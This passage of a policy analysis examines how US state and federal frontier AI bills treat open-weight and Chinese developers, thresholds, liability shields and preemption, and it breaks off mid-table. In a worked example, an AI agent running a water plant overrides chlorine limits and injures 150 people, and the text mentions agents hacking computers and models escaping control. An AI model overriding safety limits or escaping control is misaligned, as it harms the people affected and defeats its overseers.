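An open-weight developer can meet the remaining duties. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it secures its *unreleased* weights, so it is still free to release them. A developer must report a critical incident only after discovering it. If someone misuses the model on their own computer and the developer never learns of it, the developer does not break the law by failing to report it. Large open-weight developers must provide the same framework and reports as large closed ones.

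Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that the company hadn't specifically targeted open models in any state law it had endorsed, and that a model's capability is what matters. The text of the laws supports him. But a test based on capability isn't always neutral. Only developers of closed models could comply with a future law requiring developers to withdraw any model that turned out to be dangerous, even though its wording would treat open and closed models identically.

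### Chinese developers

The state laws do not protect American developers from Chinese competitors and may put them at a disadvantage. Eden (2026) argues in *New York's RAISE Act* that the law is broad enough in theory to cover Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Baidu. But if a Chinese developer has no presence in the United States, New York's attorney general has no practical way to obtain its records or collect a penalty. OpenAI would then pay to comply in New York while a foreign rival ignored the law and kept its users there.

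Federal restrictions on Chinese models could change this. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the US government accusing Alibaba of systematically prompting Anthropic's models in order to copy their abilities. WIRED reports that some AI researchers see the accusation as another form of regulatory capture. They argue that Anthropic really wants the government to ban Chinese open-weight models, so that the thousands of American businesses using them would have to buy from companies like Anthropic.

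The researchers are right about who would gain. Suppose 5,000 businesses each spend $100,000 a year running a free Chinese model on rented computers. If a ban led half of them to buy a closed American model for $200,000 a year instead, the developers of those closed models would gain $500 million a year in revenue and pay nothing to comply. But the researchers have inferred Anthropic's aim from that gain. A company whose models were being copied would complain whether or not it wanted a ban, and the government could punish the copying without banning the use of Chinese models. A public call for a ban on all Chinese open-weight models, including those nobody suspects were made by copying, would be much stronger evidence of protectionism.

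### Licences and the cost of waiting

The licence that Altman proposed in 2023 would be harder on newcomers than any of the state laws, mainly because of how long it could take to get. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier models, shows what such a licence might involve. The plan is based partly on how American officials certify new aircraft.

Before training, the developer would describe the model, predict how its abilities would grow, and get permission to start. While officials monitored the training, they and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could sell the model only after it passed every test.

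Suppose this process delays a release by six months. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has no other product would need another $180 million from investors before its first sale. OpenAI would also lose sales of the new model but could keep selling its old ones. A delay can also grow after the law has passed. The Food and Drug Administration had 60 days to reject a new drug under the 1938 law and 180 days after 1962. *Certified Safe* accepts that keeping the burden low is one of the main challenges, and would apply its process only above a high computing threshold. That would exempt developers of small models, but not a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

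New York's law bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the supervision costs. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The government's order against Fable 5 came closer to licensing, and Bullock describes it that way. Anthropic had the staff to negotiate for more than two weeks and other models to sell in the meantime, but a start-up with a single model might not have survived.

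### Thresholds that fall out of date

Ball's warning that a threshold may later cover smaller firms applies mainly to the computing test. If the cost of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $12 million by 2029, and many more companies could afford one. The revenue threshold would lose value more slowly. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million would still be worth about $370 million in today's money after a decade, far more than most start-ups earn.

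Conversely, cheaper training may let a small company build a dangerous model without reaching either threshold. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027 California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. European officials can already designate a model below their computing threshold.

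These reviews therefore matter to people who suspect that mild laws are a first step towards burdening start-ups. So far, the thresholds have changed in small developers' favour. The draft of SB 53 described in *SB 53 FAQs* set the threshold at $100 million in revenue, and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York's 2026 amendments replaced a test based on computing power with the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and so spared developers with plenty of computing power but little revenue.

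### Which rules would protect the leaders

Slow licensing would do the most to keep out American newcomers, and a ban on Chinese open-weight models the most to remove cheap foreign competition. A duty to monitor or recall every copy of a model would drive out open-weight developers. Strict audit requirements for companies of every size could also protect the leading developers. The laws that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed in Illinois, and that Anthropic endorsed in California, contain none of these measures.

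The revenue threshold is some evidence against the view that the companies wanted these laws in order to suppress competition. OpenAI pressed New York to match California, and the resulting law exempted the well-funded laboratories most likely to challenge OpenAI. OpenAI may simply have wanted identical laws, and the exemption may have been needed to pass them. But if its main aim had been to burden its challengers, it would have had reason to prefer New York's original text.

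The threshold does not show that the companies were sincere about safety either. Having few customers does not make a company's dangerous model any safer, so a developer that cared only about safety would want the rules to cover any company able to build one.

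## Whether the bills developers support would limit their liability

If frontier developers favour regulation because it limits their liability for harm, one would expect the bills they support to protect them from lawsuits. The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois do not provide this protection. Several other bills would have, and OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on one of them.

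### The shield in Illinois SB 3444

In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators considered two competing bills on frontier AI. SB 315 became the audit law. SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, offered developers a liability shield.

The liability shield in the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from the model helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

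A developer would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious danger and going ahead anyway, so a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing. To keep the shield, the developer would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its safety assessments with the model.

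These conditions would have placed almost no burden on the leading developers. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact its trade secrets. A company that obeyed another state's similar law would count as complying, and California had required much the same documents since January. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed, or by letting a federal agency test its models.

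Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the bill set a very low standard for developers (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). She explained that the law typically holds people liable for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. The bill would have made it harder to sue over an AI catastrophe than over an ordinary accident.

The bill's liability shield had no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trained a large enough model would have received the same protection as OpenAI. The bill would not have burdened OpenAI's competitors.

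### One accident with and without the shield

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs industrial equipment. Most of its competitors test whether such agents will override safety limits to finish a task sooner. The developer skips this test because its engineers wrongly assume that an earlier one covered the same danger. It has followed its published protocol, which commits it only to "appropriate testing". A water company puts the agent in charge of a treatment plant, where it overrides the limit on chlorine while nobody is watching. The water seriously injures 150 people, whose losses total $300 million.

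The developer was negligent, because a careful company would have run the test, but it was not reckless, because it did not know about the danger. If a human operator who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime, the accident counts as a critical harm and the liability shield applies.

| Rule | What victims must prove about the developer's conduct | Chance of proving it | Developer's expected payment |
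|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | It did not take reasonable care | 60% | $180 million |
| SB 3444 | It acted intentionally or recklessly | 0% | $0 |
| Strict liability | Nothing | Not needed | $300 million |

The victims have only a 60% chance under ordinary law because they must reconstruct what happened inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has the evidence about an AI system's design and training. It has drafted a model bill that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. This bill and SB 3444 treat similar disasters in opposite ways.

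Because SB 3444 protected only the developer, the victims could still have sued the water company. If that company could pay $20 million, each victim would get about $133,000 for a $2 million loss. The Future of Life Institute also complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The shield would have shifted more responsibility onto those businesses.

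Under the shield's 100-person threshold, the developer could have owed $198 million if the water had seriously injured 99 people, but nothing if it had seriously injured 100. If the victims had claimed 99 serious injuries, the developer's lawyers would have had to argue that there were more in order to avoid liability.

The shield also gave developers a reason not to look for dangers. The developer in the example kept its protection by never running the missing test. If it had run the test, seen the agent fail and released it anyway, a court might have called that reckless.

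Although SB 3444 would have given developers generous protection from liability, it would not have affected the lawsuits OpenAI already faced. Each family's claim concerns one person's death or injury, far below the bill's threshold. This suggests that the bill was not designed to protect OpenAI from those lawsuits.

### OpenAI's support and retreat

OpenAI testified for the bill. A company spokesperson said in April that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

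A better argument along these lines than OpenAI's is that full liability could lead developers to withdraw models that benefit society. Suppose a model is worth $5 billion a year to society but earns its developer only $1 billion, and causes $1.5 billion a year in expected harm. Society is $3.5 billion a year better off with the model, but if the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $500 million a year and withdraw the model. Some limit on liability could keep such a model on sale. But SB 3444 was a poor way to do this because it would have protected a dangerous model of little value just as fully and weakened developers' incentive to make either kind safer.

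Gabriel Weil, the law professor who defends lawsuits as a way to govern AI, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". According to a Transformer report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, considered it a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time". In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the shield for an endorsement.

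This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill, which required the safety protocol and the report only from developers that wanted the shield. Other developers could have ignored both without penalty. Supporting the bill's safety provisions while staying silent on the shield therefore meant supporting duties that nobody would have had without it.

Niedermeyer's stated reason has some basis in the text of SB 3444. The bill would have accepted compliance with other states' laws, and would have lapsed if Congress or federal regulators adopted overlapping requirements. Those clauses fit OpenAI's wish for matching state laws. OpenAI may have cared mostly about them, but it was at least willing to accept near-immunity for catastrophes as well. It had also tried to limit liability for general-purpose models in Europe.

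OpenAI lost little by retreating. Experts had already told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it never got out of committee. On 22 May, after the bill missed a final deadline, the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Still, OpenAI will now find it harder to ask another state for the same protection, because opponents can quote its testimony.

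### Anthropic's opposition

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in April, while OpenAI still supported it. Cesar Fernandez said a good transparency law should hold developers accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

The shield would have protected Anthropic as fully as OpenAI, so a company that favoured regulation mainly to limit its liability should have supported the bill or kept quiet. But the savings in Illinois alone would have been modest. In the earlier example of a $50 billion disaster, raising the standard of fault from negligence to gross negligence saved a developer $150 million a year. About 4% of Americans live in Illinois. If 4% of the victims also lived there, and Illinois law applied only to them, a similar change in the state would save about $6 million a year. Developers stood to gain more from the precedent, since other states or Congress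 might have copied the shield.

Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. This liability would have fallen more heavily on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI has a hugely popular consumer chatbot and already faces lawsuits over harm to teenagers, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Suppose the rule cost OpenAI $200 million a year and Anthropic $10 million. Anthropic's support would then fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, even though supporting new liability looks like a clearer sacrifice than opposing SB 3444. Its opposition to SB 3444 is better evidence of its motives, because that bill's liability shield would have treated the two companies alike.

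SB 315 grew out of SB 3261, but the final law creates no right to sue over harm to children. Both companies endorsed the law, so their disagreement over liability in Illinois ended without any change to liability.

### Care that a court cannot see

SB 3444 was an unusually weak version of an idea that has serious defenders: the law could reward a developer for satisfying an expert body that examined its model before release. Such a body might judge the developer's precautions better than a court. A court judges them after a disaster, often years later, with help from rival experts paid by the two sides, and it may be unable to tell whether the developer tested its model well.

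The earlier testing example shows how this could work. An accident would do $100 million of harm. Thorough testing costs $3 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. Now suppose that courts can't tell thorough testing from basic testing and blame the developer for half of all accidents either way.

| | Basic testing | Thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing plus expected harm | $10 million | $8 million |
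| Developer's expected cost with no shield | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| The same if experts certify only thorough testing, and certification brings a full shield | $5 million | $3 million |
| The same if $0.5 million of paperwork brings a full shield | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |

Without a liability shield, the developer saves $500,000 by doing only basic testing, although society would be $2 million better off with thorough testing. A shield for developers that satisfy a competent certifier reverses this incentive by reducing what thorough testing costs the developer from $5.5 million to $3 million. This is a genuine argument for conditional protection, and a developer could make it in good faith.

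If paperwork is enough to get the shield, however, the developer does basic testing, files its documents and pays $500,000. The shield raises its gain from skipping the thorough tests from $500,000 to $3 million. SB 3444 belongs in this row of the table because it required published documents but did not require anyone to judge whether the precautions they described were any good.

Much therefore depends on who checks the developer's work. Victims also bear their own losses even when the scheme succeeds. In the third row, the developer tests thoroughly but still causes an accident 5% of the time, and the people injured get nothing from the developer. A legislature could reward care and still compensate victims by setting up a fund for them, or by reducing what a certified developer owes without abolishing it.

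### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate outside private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence to a resulting lawsuit unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

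The shield in California's SB 813 was broader than the one in Illinois's SB 3444. It covered ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes, and protected businesses that used a model as well as the company that made it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems with the certified software in its self-driving cars, puts them on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the software's developer. If a certified chatbot had encouraged someone to kill himself, his family would have faced the same obstacle. SB 813 could therefore have done far more than SB 3444 to protect OpenAI from the kind of claims that families have brought.

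Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, sponsored the bill. The bill's supporters included academics and other AI experts, who argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. They also thought that legal clarity would help people trust and adopt the technology.

The committee's analysts expected a "check-the-box" approach to safety, in which developers would do enough to get the certificate and then stop looking for new dangers. They also feared that certifying bodies would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The attorney general could reject a body's plan but not modify it, and each body would audit its own independence from the industry. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* argues that the bill removed companies' main incentive to make their products safe, and so left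 too much to the certifiers.

Trial lawyers opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it met a good safety standard. They argued that an injured person should not lose a case because the company met a bad one.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, even though their members would have gained from its nearly complete shield against lawsuits. The Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the certifying bodies would exclude people who work in the industry. TechNet wanted the state to use established standards organisations instead. These groups speak for many businesses besides frontier developers, and they may have worried that a voluntary certificate would become compulsory in practice, since customers and juries would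 ask why a company lacked one. But if the industry had wanted protection from lawsuits above all, its lobbyists would probably have tried to fix the bill's details and keep the shield.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A court would assume due care unless the victim produced convincing evidence to the contrary. This gave developers much less protection, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless.

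Later versions of SB 813 dropped even the presumption. By July 2026 the bill had become a plan for official auditing standards, and McNerney agreed to a clause on how courts should treat the audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit done to an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

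The clause leaves developers' liability roughly as it was under ordinary negligence law. The law does not require audits, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable. The state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation.

Neither committee's analysis lists a frontier developer among the bill's registered supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic would have benefited from the original liability shield, but that isn't evidence that they asked for it.

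### Federal proposals to reduce liability

Dean Ball, whose private governance framework would similarly give certified developers legal protection, expected developers to seek such a deal from Congress. In an article excerpted on the California State Senate's *In The News* page, he called a federal standard that shields developers from most liability the industry's "lowest-hanging fruit". He thought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and even Meta could agree on something. Anthropic later opposed SB 3444, which suggests that agreement on a shield, at least, would be harder than he expected.

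Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower exchange in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025. The bill would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its model makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and update documents on how the model works, what it is for and where it fails. Reckless developers would get no protection. Congress has not passed the bill.

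If a doctor used a model to read a scan and it missed a tumour, under the RISE Act the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. The act's disclosures would do more for safety than those in SB 3444, because a doctor who learns that a model misses one small tumour in ten can ask a colleague to check the scan. But only the developer can fix the model, and the act would weaken its reason to do so. The act would not protect a developer from lawsuits by a teenager's family or by a stranger whose savings an agent stole, since neither was a professional's client.

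The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 recommends that Congress preempt state laws that penalise a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law. It also warns against open-ended liability that would encourage excessive litigation. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. If criminals used a model to black out a city, the recommendation would protect the developer from state penalties, but whether it also barred the victims' claims for damages would depend on how Congress worded the statute. It would not cover the accident at the water plant, where no third party broke the law. The framework is not binding unless Congress acts on it.

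### Federal proposals to increase liability

Other federal proposals would increase developers' liability. That same month Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, circulated a draft called the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would require developers and businesses that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm, and would make them liable if they did not. The law firm compares this to manufacturers' liability for their products. The draft would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections.

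Blackburn's bill would also end Section 230, according to PYMNTS, a news site on payments and technology. That would probably hurt Google and Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic, because the statute covers what users post, and many lawyers doubt that it extends to text written by a company's own chatbot. The bill would therefore affect frontier developers differently, even though it would make all of them easier to sue.

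Demands for liability grew after AI agents broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that others misuse. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

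A week later Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The victims at the water plant are third parties, the group Weil worries about most. If a new law raised their chance of winning from 60% to 80%, the developer's expected payment would rise from $180 million to $240 million.

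The draft has better prospects than it did in October. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could still veto them.

### Bills the developers backed and bills that would benefit them

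The table separates what OpenAI and Anthropic did from what each proposal would do for them.

| Proposal | Effect on developers' liability | Who backed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Near-immunity for catastrophes | OpenAI, which later disavowed the shield; Anthropic opposed it | Stalled in committee, May 2026 |
| California SB 813, original text | Complete defence for certified models | Fathom and individual experts; business groups opposed it | Amended |
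| California SB 813, final text | Almost none | Fathom and AI safety groups; some business groups opposed it | Signed September 2026 |
| RISE Act | Immunity for some errors in professional use | Senator Lummis | Not passed |
| White House framework | Protection from state penalties for others' misuse | Trump administration | Recommendation only |
| Blackburn draft | New duty to prevent harm | Senator Blackburn | Discussion draft |
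| CLAIM Act | Easier suits by third parties | Representative Trahan | Draft |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | OpenAI and Anthropic | Signed July 2026 |

Of these proposals, only SB 3444 combined a large reduction in liability with support from a frontier developer. OpenAI's support for it is the best direct evidence that the company would accept safety rules in exchange for protection from lawsuits, and is stronger evidence than guesses about who would benefit from the other bills. The only evidence the bill provides about Anthropic is that the company turned down the same bargain.

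OpenAI endorsed SB 315 even though the bill offered no liability shield and required an annual audit that may give plaintiffs new evidence against the company. If OpenAI had wanted regulation only in exchange for immunity, it could have withdrawn its support for both this bill and SB 3444. It may have wanted matching state laws more than the shield, or it may have been trying to repair its reputation after the criticism of SB 3444. It may also hope to win protection from Congress later.

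Developers also influence their liability by keeping new forms of it out of bills, which is less visible than asking for a liability shield. When Senator Wiener announced changes to California's SB 53 in 2025, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Leaving out SB 1047's liability provision did not change ordinary negligence law, but it spared developers a new and possibly expensive duty. Anthropic endorsed the bill only after that change, so its support for SB 53 does not show that it would have accepted a law that increased its liability.

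Members of Congress who write AI safety rules may also insist on more liability. Trahan co-wrote the Great American AI Act, the draft federal framework, and also wrote the CLAIM Act. Developers that want Democratic votes for a single national standard may have to accept rules that make it easier to sue them.

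## Federal bills that override state law: stability or a ceiling on regulation

If Congress writes a national standard for frontier AI, it will have to decide what happens to state laws. A developer that asks Congress to override them may want one rule it can plan around, or to stop states from passing stricter rules. An override can do both, so the request alone does not show why the developer made it.

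### Minimums and maximums

A federal minimum, which lawyers call a floor, lets states demand more of companies. The minimum wage works this way, and employers in Illinois have to pay the state's higher rate. A federal maximum, or ceiling, forbids states to add to the federal requirements, as with the nutrition label on a box of cereal.

A federal maximum gives developers more certainty than a federal minimum, because under a minimum any state can raise the requirements next year. But a maximum can be strict. Suppose complying with a federal minimum costs a developer $50 million a year, and there is a 30% chance that a state will add requirements that raise the cost to $150 million. The average cost is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 150, or $80 million. A developer that cares only about average costs would accept a federal maximum that cost up to $80 million a year to comply with. One that valued certainty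 for its own sake would accept a somewhat stricter maximum.

A federal maximum would currently remove few actual conflicts between state laws. CSIS sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, which appear in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts as well as in the three existing state laws. As long as states keep copying each other, a federal maximum would mainly block laws that no state has passed yet. It would therefore do little for a developer that only wants to avoid contradictory duties, but much more for one that expects states to become stricter.

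### The moratorium and the executive order

The ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have limited state regulation without setting any federal requirements. Stability was therefore a poor reason to support it, unless a developer expected Congress to set those requirements soon. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a moratorium. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes a New York Times essay in which Amodei argued against the freeze.

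President Trump's December 2025 order, which told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, may have made the rules less predictable. Until a court rules on such a challenge, a developer has to obey the state law without knowing whether it will survive. Parekh notes that both Republican and Democratic states still kept legislating.

OpenAI had already asked California to defer to federal rules, which is close to the order's aim. Amodei said in a post on X in early December 2026 that Anthropic had fought several attempts to override state law. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, translates the post in full. He added that parts of the government had treated Anthropic with hostility, partly because it was willing to fight for regulation. If he is right, Anthropic's position has harmed it, though the Pentagon dispute began over the terms of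 a contract.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock describes it as a real compromise. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted substantial duties for developers, while Trahan, who favoured more oversight, accepted a broad override of state law. The House Democrats' own commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

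DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the 269-page draft, describes the draft's requirements for developers. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body.

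Large developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator, licensed by CAISI, to audit them twice a year and whenever CAISI asked. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and would have to alert the federal or state attorneys general to any imminent catastrophic risk. The federal attorney general, and in some circumstances state attorneys general, could then seek civil penalties. States would lose the power to write these rules but could still help enforce them.

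Bullock thinks the draft's greatest strength is the power to make further rules. CAISI would get $100 million a year and would have to write rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest, the minimum content of an audit, and when an evaluator loses its licence. He argues that AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, possibly within two. If it does, heavier regulation may be necessary. Officials cannot build the expertise for that in a few months, but even a modest programme would give them practice.

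He also found a serious gap in the draft. It let CAISI punish a developer for failing to hire an evaluator or for withholding records, but did not make clear what would happen if the evaluator found the developer's precautions inadequate. A developer might be able to pay for the audit and then carry on despite its criticism.

In return, the draft would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe to deploy. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a think-tank analysis from American Action Forum, emphasises that states would largely keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. It also reports supporters' argument that a single national baseline would help innovation by reducing fragmentation.

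### Bullock's case for a narrower override

The division between development and deployment is not always clear. If a state forbids chatbots to flirt with children, and a company can reliably prevent this only by training its model differently, then a law nominally about deployment also regulates development.

Bullock expects courts to judge such a law by what it does, however it is labelled. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law reserved the regulation of slaughterhouses to the federal government, and the Court found that the ban in effect regulated them. The Great American AI Act is worded somewhat more narrowly than the federal meat statute, but Bullock thinks judges would reason similarly.

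On his reading, the draft would almost certainly override a Colorado law unrelated to catastrophes and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override several states' laws on chatbots and children. He thinks it makes no political sense to override popular child-safety laws with a bill that contains no child-safety provisions.

He is more concerned about laws that states have not yet passed. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, and he expects them to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. The draft would block any of these laws that regulate AI development. If Congress then failed to act, a framework from 2026 could govern far more capable models.

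Bullock therefore concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, although he called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed. He would accept federal rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects. He also warned against simply rejecting the bill, because without a statute officials would keep improvising, as they did with Fable 5.

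The draft would not have given developers much stability either. Its disclosure and audit duties would have expired after three years, as would the override unless Congress renewed it. That is shorter than the life of a developer's data centres, and developers would also have had to wait for CAISI to write the detailed rules. Three years might have satisfied a company that wanted to get through a few dangerous years without state interference, but one that cared most about long-term planning should have asked for a longer term.

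### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the bill keeps the licensed evaluators and would override state laws that seek to govern "frontier AI", such as those of California, New York and Illinois, but explicitly spares child-safety laws and some others.

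These changes answer Bullock's complaint about unrelated laws fairly well, but not his concern about future laws. The FRONTIER Act still sets a maximum on frontier AI regulation because it reserves that subject to Congress. A state law requiring stronger precautions against catastrophe in 2028 would fall within that subject.

The bill was before Congress on 20 October, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), and has not become law. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. The Democrats, who will then control both chambers, may want a stricter bill or a narrower override.

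OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that these requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist.

Any federal law that overrides state law could leave a gap in regulation. If the override took effect at once but officials needed two years to develop the federal tests, developers would face neither the state rules nor the full federal ones in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was ready. A developer that mainly wanted stability should have no objection, since it would always know which rule applied.

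### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly shown lawmakers its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

The 37-page draft bill described in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) was unfinished when last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section, three possible titles and blanks for some of the penalties. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would regulate the largest developers, which would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to check their models every 180 days.

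Officials could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials could not block a model because it was likely to cause a financial crash by giving millions of investors the same bad advice, however large the losses.

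The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public.

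Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and could certify themselves. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Anthropic's draft would override state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but not laws on matters such as child safety, privacy and civil rights. Anthropic had endorsed the Illinois audit law only months earlier. If Congress passed the draft in 2027, the Illinois audits, which are due to start in January 2028, would never begin. Federal evaluations would replace them and take place twice as often, but Illinois legislators had deliberately tightened the rules on who could be an auditor, and the draft has no such standards.

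Parts of the draft were stricter than the alternatives. It covered models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing power that the state laws set as their threshold. It also gave officials an explicit way to stop a dangerous model, which none of the three state laws does. Hashim, who attacks the draft as a whole, praises its provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on AI systems that do AI research.

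### The dispute over blocking a model

Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The main reason comes from Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and it is that the draft would bar state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States would lose a power they rarely use, and the new federal power might be too hard to use.

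Calvin also objects that the judge must weigh the harm of suspending the model but is not told to weigh the harm of leaving it available. The imbalance is real, though perhaps smaller than it appears. The judge could not order a suspension without first finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, so the danger would already be the main subject of the case. The wording would matter most when the evidence was uncertain, because a judge in doubt would have an explicit list of reasons to refuse.

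Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wants officials to suspend a model first and argue afterwards. He reasons in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that some AI disasters cannot be undone, so the usual weighing of benefits and drawbacks doesn't apply. He also thinks the order against Fable 5 was handled terribly, and would prefer a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court.

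Whether officials should suspend a model before a court rules depends partly on how often their suspicions are correct. Suppose they suspect a model that brings in $20 million a day, and the court needs ten days to decide. An immediate suspension costs $200 million in sales. If the suspicion is correct, leaving the model available creates a 2% chance of $50 billion in damage during those ten days, an expected loss of $1 billion. As in the earlier example, the developer has $30 billion in assets and cannot pay more than that.

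| How often officials are right | Cost of suspending at once | Expected damage from waiting | Part of the damage the developer would pay |
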